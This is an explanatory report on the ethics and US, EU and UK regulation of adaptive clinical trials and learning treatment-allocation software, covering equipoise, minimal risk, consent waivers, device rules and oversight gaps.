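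*Clinical trialist perspectives on the ethics of adaptive clinical trials* (Legocki, Meurer and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of 53 experts who were helping to plan adaptive trials in emergency neurology in 2011. Most academic doctors, officials, patient advocates and consultant statisticians thought that such designs definitely or probably had ethical advantages for patients. The academic biostatisticians' answers ranged from "possibly" to "probably not". The experts' worries included whether patients could make an informed decision about joining and whether staff might change whom they enrolled as the trial went on.

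There were only five academic biostatisticians and six consultants, so the split between them may mean little. About ten respondents were also investigators on the project, and Berry, who designs adaptive trials professionally, co-wrote the paper. The simulated trials in which the odds shifted the wrong way give the sceptics some support. Legocki and colleagues also cite a study of a hypothetical trial in which more people agreed to take part when the odds would shift with the results. That would help recruitment, but some of them may have thought the odds would shift to suit them personally.

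*Is equipoise a useful concept to justify randomised controlled trials* (Memon, Asif and colleagues, 2023) reports the views of 75 clinicians in Pakistan on a trial of a talking therapy for young people at risk of self-harm. The trial compared the therapy plus usual treatment with usual treatment alone. Of the 35 clinicians recruiting patients for the trial, 89% preferred the therapy, as did 90% of the 40 who were not involved. Even so, about 90% of all the clinicians thought the trial was necessary.

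Memon and colleagues conclude that clinicians in Pakistan accept clinical equipoise as a justification for trials. The clinicians' answers don't fit Freedman's definition well, because nearly all of them had the same preference. The strongest argument that equipoise existed is that they admitted this preference had no firm basis. The survey could not count clinicians who were personally undecided, because the researchers had removed the "not sure" option to stop people from choosing the middle of the scale.

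Professionals disagree about what makes randomisation acceptable. Relias Media's *Variation in Ethical Justification of Randomized Clinical Trials* describes a review that found ten kinds of justification in 273 articles. Half involved uncertainty on the part of the profession, the doctor or the patient, and the others included social value and consent alone. Two committee members who both say a trial is in equipoise may therefore mean different things.

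In *Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of Clinical Trials*, Youssef, Nichol and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 people involved in trials of AI software that checks for diabetic eye disease without a doctor. The interviewees thought the usual principles of research ethics still applied but were harder to put into practice. One asked what "usual care" means in a clinic that already has another AI system. Others asked how to explain risks that nobody has measured in under-represented groups, and whether patients should share in the benefit when a developer uses their images to improve a product.

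This last concern would apply to the hospital even if nobody objected to the random draw. A patient might be happy to let a computer choose between A and B but refuse to let a company train its next product on her record. The hospital would need to ask her about each separately.

### What opinion can settle

Ratings of Doctor Jones do not show how many of the hospital's patients would refuse. If 40% of people rate an experiment below both drugs, the share of patients who would refuse is not necessarily 40%. Courtright and colleagues report that hypothetical preferences are the best single predictor of whether people later enrol, but the hospital could estimate the refusal rate by asking its first 100 patients. If 20 declined, the true rate would probably be between 13% and 29%.

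The reasons people give are more useful, because they show what staff need to explain. Many patients will assume that someone already knows which drug is better, so the doctor should first say that her colleagues disagree. She should also say that an outside committee has approved the draw and that the patient can refuse it, two things that nobody told the people who read about Doctor Jones. Some patients will decline because of this information, but a hospital that withholds it to keep recruitment high risks losing patients' trust when they find out.

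Whether it is right to randomise patients does not depend on how popular the practice is. Public approval would not justify including a drug that no informed doctor would prescribe, and disapproval would not make it harmful to randomise patients between treatments A and B. Opinion matters more in decisions about waiving consent, because one argument for a waiver is that patients would hardly mind, and the majorities in favour of written consent are evidence against that.

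In the scenarios that Heck and Vogt used, the experiment ends and everyone then gets the better option. Meyer and colleagues tested whether this ending matters by leaving it out for some participants. Across 1,302 people, the ratings hardly changed. But participants who read the shorter version were not told that the experiment would go on forever, so the study cannot show what people would think of a permanent exploration floor. The hospital would have to ask its patients directly whether they would accept a 5% chance of getting the drug that has done worse for years.

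## What law and review bodies require

The hospital would need permission to give patients a 5% chance of receiving the drug that is doing worse so far, even if every patient it asked would accept that chance. As of October 2026, a US reviewer would want to know whether the plan is research, whether the FDA regulates it, whether its risk is minimal, and whether the hospital may go ahead without asking patients.

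### Whether it counts as research

The Common Rule is a set of regulations that most US federal departments apply to the research on people they conduct or fund. It defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The hospital's random draw is systematic, so its plan fits the definition if the hospital hopes that other hospitals will use the answer.

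A purely internal project is harder to classify, such as one whose managers say they only want to know which drug to stock. The definition depends on what the activity is designed to do, so one hospital could run the software as research while its neighbour ran identical software as service improvement. The UK's Health Research Authority has a simpler test. In its decision tool, randomising participants to different groups points towards research, whatever the managers plan to do with the result.

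Funding also affects which rules apply. A project that a hospital pays for itself may fall outside the Common Rule, unless the hospital has promised to apply the rule to all its research. The FDA's regulations cover investigations of the products it regulates, whoever pays for them.

### Whether the FDA regulates it

Drugs A and B are already licensed, but under FDA regulations, giving people a marketed drug is still an experiment unless it is done in the course of medical practice. Assigning the drugs by chance to learn which one works better probably goes beyond medical practice.

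The hospital would probably not have to apply to the FDA first. Studies of licensed drugs are exempt if they don't aim to change the drug's label and don't use the drug in a way that makes it significantly riskier. To qualify, the study must also follow the FDA's rules on ethics committees and consent, so those rules can bind the hospital even if nobody at the agency ever sees its plan.

The FDA may also regulate the trial because of the software itself. If the software counts as a medical device, testing it on patients is a device investigation, and the FDA must approve the study if the device poses a significant risk. Software that chooses a drug for a serious infection by itself might well pose such a risk. If the committee decides that the risk is not significant, the study can start without FDA approval. That decision does not settle the question of consent, because "non-significant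 risk" and "minimal risk" are separate findings with different purposes, as the FDA points out in *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023).

### Whether the risk is minimal

The Common Rule and the FDA's regulations have shared a definition of minimal risk since 1991. Research is minimal risk if its anticipated harm or discomfort is no more likely and no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations and tests.

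The review board counts only the risks that come from the research, not the danger of the patient's infection. These risks are hard to identify when both drugs are standard. OHRP's *Draft Guidance on Disclosing Reasonably Foreseeable Risks in Research* (2014) turned the office's reasoning about SUPPORT into a general rule. If joining a study changes the risks someone faces, the difference is a risk of the research, even if every treatment in the study is standard care. OHRP added that the risks of two standard treatments can differ by any amount, and that doctors may already know that one carries a significantly higher risk of death.

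In the year when the hospital's doctors chose between the drugs by habit, 550 patients got A and 450 got B. Assigning the drugs at random with even odds would have barely changed those totals, but about 500 of the 1,000 patients would have got a different drug from the one their doctor picked. In OHRP's view, any difference in risk between the drugs is a research risk for those 500 people.

OHRP treats randomisation like any other way of assigning treatment. If the software gave everyone A in order to study the results, about 450 patients would get a different drug from the one they would otherwise have received, even though nothing was randomised. So the hospital could not avoid the question by switching to a system that always picks the treatment that looks best so far.

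Commenters on OHRP's plans disagreed about which risks investigators can foresee. A few proposed numerical thresholds, such as the harm affecting 5% of patients or a trial linking it to the treatment with a p-value below 0.10. OHRP set no number, but concluded that if a study is partly meant to evaluate a risk someone has already identified, researchers should nearly always treat that risk as foreseeable and tell participants about it. OHRP thought it wrong for a funder and its researchers to know about a risk while the people exposed to it did not.

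This is a sound rule for what to put on a consent form, but it doesn't settle the two-drug case. If nobody knows whether A or B is worse, moving a patient from one to the other adds no harm on average, and a board could call the research minimal risk. SMART's committee granted its waiver on much the same grounds. Another board could consider how large the difference between the drugs might be. If one drug's recovery rate is 4 percentage points lower, one in 25 patients who get it will fail to recover because of it, which is a far greater risk than that of a routine blood test.

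For a serious infection, the second approach is more convincing. One commenter told OHRP that a study comparing two stroke treatments, with death and brain damage as its main outcomes, involved much greater than minimal risk. The first approach is more reasonable for a comparison of two skin creams, where the worst likely result is a rash lasting another week.

OHRP (2014) extended the comment period for the draft guidance, and the trade report *Standard of Care Draft Guidance Praised, Criticized* says that many people had written on both sides by the time it closed on 22 January 2015. OHRP appears never to have finalised the draft, but it had described the main idea as its existing interpretation of the regulations, so a hospital would be unwise to ignore it.

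### Whether the board can waive consent

The US Common Rule has allowed waivers of consent for minimal-risk research since 1991, but until recently the FDA's regulations allowed research without consent only in certain life-threatening situations, emergency research and some military operations. In December 2016 Congress gave the FDA power to add an exception for minimal-risk research, and in 2017 the agency said it would not object to such waivers in the meantime. The FDA issued its final rule in December 2023, and it took effect on 22 January 2024. The trade site report *FDA Exception from the Requirement to obtain Informed Consent* gives studies comparing approved products as an example of research the rule could make possible.

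Under both sets of regulations, a board must now find and document five things before it waives consent:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk.
2. Researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
3. If it uses identifiable information or samples, researchers could not practicably use anonymous ones instead.
4. The waiver will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare.
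5. Where appropriate, participants or their representatives will get further information afterwards.

The hospital would probably fail on the second point even if its board accepted the first. The FDA says that if researchers can practicably do sound research with only consenting people, they should. A study can meet this requirement if asking for consent would, for example, bias the results or delay the study so long that it raised scientific or ethical concerns, even if the study would still be possible without the waiver. An investigator's reluctance to ask is not a valid reason. Federal advisers whose recommendations the FDA cites also thought that convenience, cost and speed could not settle the matter by themselves. Asking 1,000 patients for consent would take about 50 hours of doctors' time a year, which is a matter of convenience and cost.

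The hospital's best reply is that some patients cannot answer a request for consent. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 arrive confused or unconscious. A comparison among the other 850 would still be fair, but it might not show which drug is better for the sickest patients. That kind of bias can justify a waiver, though the hospital could first try asking relatives. If the board waived consent for the whole study, the FDA's rule would not oblige the hospital to ask the 850 who could answer. One commenter wanted the rule to require consent from everyone whom researchers could practicably ask, but the agency declined because it worried about confusing boards and departing from the Common Rule. A board can still impose that condition itself, and it should do so in this case.

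On the fourth point, FDA says that boards may consider whether the people in a study would generally object to a waiver, so surveys in which respondents favour written consent are relevant. But FDA refused to require proof that a majority would agree to take part, because people's reasons vary and collecting it could delay research.

Replacing the usual form with a short conversation does not avoid these tests. The regulations list what researchers must tell participants, including the study's purpose, the risks and the alternatives. If the doctor's three-minute explanation omits anything on the list, the board must approve an "alteration" of consent, which requires the same five findings. If the board thinks the risk is more than minimal, the doctor must cover the whole list, however briefly.

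The exception for emergency research does not apply here either. It requires, among other things, that patients' lives are in danger, that the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and that taking part may benefit the patients themselves. The hospital does not meet the second condition, because it has two drugs that its own doctors prescribe with confidence.

FDA received comments both for and against waivers in learning health systems, and made no special rule either way. It refused to name any kind of study that would always qualify, and said that boards must decide case by case. It also said that a study loses its waiver if a later change takes it beyond minimal risk. If the hospital added a third drug with worse side effects, it could not rely on the approval it got for the first two.

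### The EU, the UK and the Declaration of Helsinki

EU law has no general waiver for minimal-risk trials of medicines. Its Clinical Trials Regulation treats a study as a trial if, for example, the decision to prescribe the drug is made together with the decision to include the patient, as it is in the hospital's draw.

Some low-risk cluster trials, in which researchers assign treatments to whole groups, can use a simplified form of consent. Staff tell patients about the trial beforehand and may include anyone who doesn't object. The trial must take place in a single country whose law permits simplified consent, and its patients must get only standard treatment with licensed drugs used as licensed. The researchers must also have a scientific reason for assigning treatments by group. Britain's amended trial regulations, in force since April 2026, allow a similar approach.

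The hospital would not qualify under the European rule, because it randomises each patient separately. It might if, like SMART, it switched the whole hospital between drugs each month. But it would then make 12 assignments a year instead of 1,000, so an algorithm that shifts the odds would have very little to learn from. The rule makes consent easiest for the kind of trial least suited to learning software. It still requires more than SMART's waiver did, because patients must hear about the trial in time to refuse.

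In Europe too, software that its maker intends to choose treatments is generally a medical device, and a study of its safety or performance needs a written plan, an ethics review and consent. A national authority can suspend or end the study. In the UK, the maker of a device that is not yet on the market must notify the medicines and devices regulator before testing it on patients. A hospital that tests a new drug-choosing program and uses it to compare two drugs may therefore have to follow the rules for both device studies and drug trials.

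The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, last revised in October 2024, is the medical profession's own international standard for research on patients. Under it, researchers must test a new treatment against the best proven one. They may use something less effective only for compelling scientific reasons, and only if the people who get it face no additional risk of serious or irreversible harm. Comparing drugs A and B is allowed while nobody knows which is better. Once A has proved better, a 5% exploration floor for B would break the rule, because a patient whose infection goes uncured can suffer irreversible harm.

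The Declaration is stricter on consent than US law. It requires consent from every participant who can give it. A committee can approve research on people too ill to consent if the study cannot wait for a representative's consent, and can approve the use of stored data or samples when consent would be impracticable. But no exception for low-risk research allows a conscious adult to be given one of two drugs at random without consent. Some opponents of FDA's rule raised this conflict, and the agency answered that the rule upholds the Declaration's underlying principles and respects persons by protecting participants' welfare and informing them afterwards. That is a weaker kind of respect, because a patient who learns a month later that their drug was chosen at random can no longer refuse it.

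### Rules for trials that adapt

Regulators and drug companies agree common guidelines through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is a draft guideline for trials meant to confirm that a treatment works. It defines an adaptive design as one that allows planned changes to the trial based on results from its participants. The investigators must write the possible changes into the protocol before the trial starts.

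Allocation odds that change during a trial can meet this definition. Nobody knows in advance what odds Thompson's rule will give the 200th patient, but the investigators can specify the rule beforehand, including the prior and the waiting time for results. ICH lists changes to participant allocation as a type of adaptation. The guideline would not cover an unplanned change, such as the software company replacing the rule halfway through because a newer one looked better.

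The draft also doesn't cover changes based entirely on outside information, such as when REMAP-CAP stopped its steroid comparison because of another trial's result. It doesn't forbid such changes, which can be the most important ones for patients, but investigators have to look elsewhere for guidance on them.

ICH accepts that adaptation can have ethical advantages. For example, stopping a trial early once the evidence is convincing means fewer people get an inferior treatment. It also wants designers to give a compelling reason for adapting and to compare their plan with alternatives, including a trial that doesn't adapt, on measures such as power and the reliability of each decision. It warns that if a trial changes its size in response to the measured effect and the analysts don't account for this, the chance of a false positive can rise from 5% to over 10%.

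Adaptation may also not be worthwhile when patients enrol quickly compared with the time it takes to measure the outcome. This applies to the hospital, which waits thirty days for each result.

The draft also leaves room for human judgement. Suppose a trial plans to continue with whichever of two doses works better, but the interim results show similar benefit and an unexpected danger at the higher dose. ICH recommends statistical methods that remain valid if the monitoring committee then departs from the planned rule. Learning software that updates a patient's chances of receiving each treatment overnight has no step for human review unless somebody builds one in.

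The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) had not finalised E20, its guideline on adaptive designs for clinical trials, by early October 2026. It had endorsed the draft in June 2025 and opened it to comment. *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline*, published by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), includes requests for explicit recognition of platform trials and other complex designs, which the working group would consider. EMA's page on the guideline, *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*, still carried a request for input in the summer of 2026. The final guideline named in *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, a report on the June 2026 meeting by the Swiss regulator Swissmedic, is a different one. The next ICH meeting is due in Prague on 17 and 18 November.

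The guideline that did become final in June is an annex to ICH's rules of good clinical practice. *EMA publishes Consolidated ICH E6(R3) Guideline*, another trade site report, says the annex covers pragmatic trials and trials that use data from routine care. The annex takes effect in the EU on 15 January 2027. It is the new guideline closest to the hospital's situation, but it applies to work that people already recognise as a trial.

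The FDA's guidance on Bayesian statistics, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), is also a draft, published in January with the label "Not for implementation". According to the FDA's summary, it covers the use of Bayesian methods to draw a trial's main conclusions about whether a drug is safe and effective. It includes advice on borrowing information from earlier trials and on how strong the evidence must be to count as success. Thompson's rule is Bayesian too, but it is a method for assigning patients to drugs. A regulator that accepts a Bayesian analysis of a trial with coin-flip assignment could still reject a trial with shifting odds, however its investigators analysed the data.

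### Updating a model and randomising a patient

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer make software updates that the FDA has authorised in advance. A change outside the plan may need a new submission.

Suppose the company behind the hospital's software gets approval for a plan to retrain the model every three months on new patients, as long as the model's predictions on a separate set of records get no worse. One quarter, the estimated recovery rate on A rises from 77% to 79%, and the company releases the new version under the plan. Its engineers then notice that hardly anyone takes B any more, so the estimate for B is going out of date. They want the software to assign 10% of patients to B to improve the next round of training data.

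The plan does not authorise the 10% draw. The FDA has judged whether the software will stay safe and effective when retraining changes it. The draw gives patients a drug partly so that the company can learn from them, which makes it a clinical investigation that needs its own ethics review and a separate decision on consent.

| Step | Could a change control plan cover it? | Does it need research review? |
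|---|---|---|
| Re-estimate recovery rates from what doctors prescribe | Yes | Only if the aim is also to produce general knowledge |
| Recommend A more often because the estimates favour it | Yes, if the plan describes this kind of change | As above |
| Send 10% of patients to B by chance | Only the software's side of it | Yes |
| Add drug C to the options | Possibly, but a new submission is more likely | Yes, if the software is randomising patients |

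If the FDA cleared a product with a built-in random draw, the company could sell it, but each hospital would still need approval to use the draw on its patients. Similarly, a review board that approves a year of random assignment does not authorise the company to sell next year's model.

The EU's AI Act similarly allows for planned updates. A high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. But if the system keeps learning in use, changes that its provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. Providers must also limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect the data it later learns from.

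That last duty concerns software design and does not excuse anyone from the rules on trials, though it could be read as a reason to explore. A system that stops prescribing B after an unlucky start creates such a loop, and sending some patients to B at random would break it. The provider could instead meet the duty by retraining the system on data from a properly approved study. These duties were not yet in force in October 2026, because an amending law that took effect that July had postponed the duties on high-risk AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

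### Who can stop it

Several people outside the research team can interrupt a trial, though their powers differ. If a learning system is in routine use, there may be nobody outside the hospital with both the information and the authority to interrupt it.

| | Randomised trial | Learning system that nobody has classed as research |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Can leave the study and be treated outside it | Can refuse a drug, but may not know about the draw |
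| Treating doctor | Can take her patient out | Can usually override the software for her patient |
| Monitoring committee | Sees interim results and can advise stopping | None, unless the hospital appoints one |
| Ethics committee | Can suspend or end its approval | No authority |
| FDA | Can halt a study that needed its permission | Can act against the software if it is a device |
| Whoever runs it | The sponsor or investigators can stop | The hospital can switch it off, and the supplier can withdraw it |

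The ethics committee has the most direct power over the hospital's two-drug trial, because the trial would probably not need prior FDA permission for the drugs. Under regulations that FDA cites, an ethics committee can withdraw its approval if researchers break its conditions or if the study is associated with unexpected serious harm to participants. The monitoring committee usually only advises, but a sponsor that ignores its advice has to explain why. US regulations require a monitoring committee only for emergency research without consent, so for most trials having one is good practice or a condition that the ethics committee or funder sets.

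When the software is in routine use, the hospital's managers have the power to stop it but may have no reason to investigate it. US hospitals must report deaths that a device may have caused, but a patient who dies of her infection after the software assigned her B looks like any other patient whose treatment failed. Only a comparison between groups would show that B was killing more people, and nobody has a legal duty to make that comparison while the system is running as ordinary care.

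Doctors' overrides do not fill this gap, because each doctor treats too few patients to notice a small rise in deaths. Suppose 20 doctors at a hospital each treat 50 patients a year, half the patients get treatment B, and B causes two extra deaths in every 100 people who take it. The hospital would have ten extra deaths a year, but each doctor would see on average one every two years and couldn't tell it from bad luck.

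The company can see results from many hospitals, so it could detect a difference sooner than any of them, but it also has a commercial interest in keeping the software on. The FDA can order some device recalls, but only after it learns that something is wrong, and it has no such power over software that falls outside the definition of a device.

### Gaps, and proposals for filling them

The most serious gap concerns systems that nobody classes as research. The US definition of research depends on purpose, and hospitals describe their own purposes. Britain's question about randomisation would identify any system that deliberately assigns treatments at random. It would miss a program that never randomises but moves hundreds of patients from one drug to another each time it updates. On OHRP's reasoning, such a change can alter patients' risks just as much. A better test might be whether the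 software changes patients' treatment in order to learn from the result. This would exclude a model that only updates its estimates, and include one that presents exploratory treatment choices as ordinary recommendations.

FDA's waiver rule also sets no time limit on studies without consent. Some commenters asked for a limit of one year, but the agency refused, saying that such limits would add no protection and might stifle research. This reasoning is right for a study of stored tumour samples, where the risk to patients hardly depends on how long the analysis takes. It is less convincing for a system that goes on assigning new patients indefinitely, because the case for randomising them weakens as it becomes clearer which treatment is better.

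Regular review could serve the same purpose as a time limit, but the Common Rule now requires less of it. Since the rule's 2017 revision, boards no longer have to keep reviewing research that qualifies for expedited review, as many minimal-risk studies do, though they may choose to. The FDA kept its requirement for continuing review, so the two-drug trial would go back to its board at least once a year. But a board might never again review a federally funded test of a learning alert that involved no drug or device. Boards can already fix this by requiring annual review whenever the software keeps learning.

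Commenters on the same rule suggested a central registry of everyone in minimal-risk research, to track the combined effect of several studies on one person. FDA turned this down, partly because a national list of research participants would create new privacy risks. But risks do add up in a hospital with many learning systems. If ten systems each add a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm, they together add about a 1 in 100 chance for a patient exposed to all of them. The hospital already holds the patient's records, so it could count her studies without a national list.

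Others asked FDA to require a notice describing studies that go ahead without consent, either given to each participant or made public. FDA thought this unnecessary for minimal-risk research, although a review board can require that participants be given information afterwards. Notice would be a very small burden on a hospital, and it is the only one of these proposals that would let outsiders discover a system its own managers have stopped watching.

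Review boards also lack worked examples. One commenter told OHRP that boards needed annotated cases to use as precedents. The FDA promised guidance on which kinds of study are likely to qualify for a waiver. Examples would be especially useful for comparisons of two licensed drugs, where one board may see no added risk and another may see a 4-point difference in survival.

*Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Shanmugam, Rajendran and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 papers and 19 official documents from several jurisdictions and found that regulators' expectations for software remained fragmented. It recommends oversight throughout a product's life, with version records, checks for bias and monitoring after sale, instead of a single test before sale. This would help to detect a model that gets worse, but it would protect patients from needless exploration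 only if the monitoring also covered how many people the software sends to each treatment and what happens to them.

One way to combine these ideas would be to require two approvals for any device that both updates its model and randomises treatment. The regulator would approve the limits on changes to the model. An ethics committee would approve the randomisation for a year at a time, including the lowest and highest probability of assigning each treatment. The software would log the probabilities used for each patient and send the totals to a monitoring committee outside the hospital. If the ethics committee did not renew its approval, doctors would choose the treatment, but the model could keep updating from what they prescribed. Regulators could try this without a new statute wherever the system already counts as research. Elsewhere, it would depend on hospitals volunteering, or on insurers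 and accrediting bodies requiring it.
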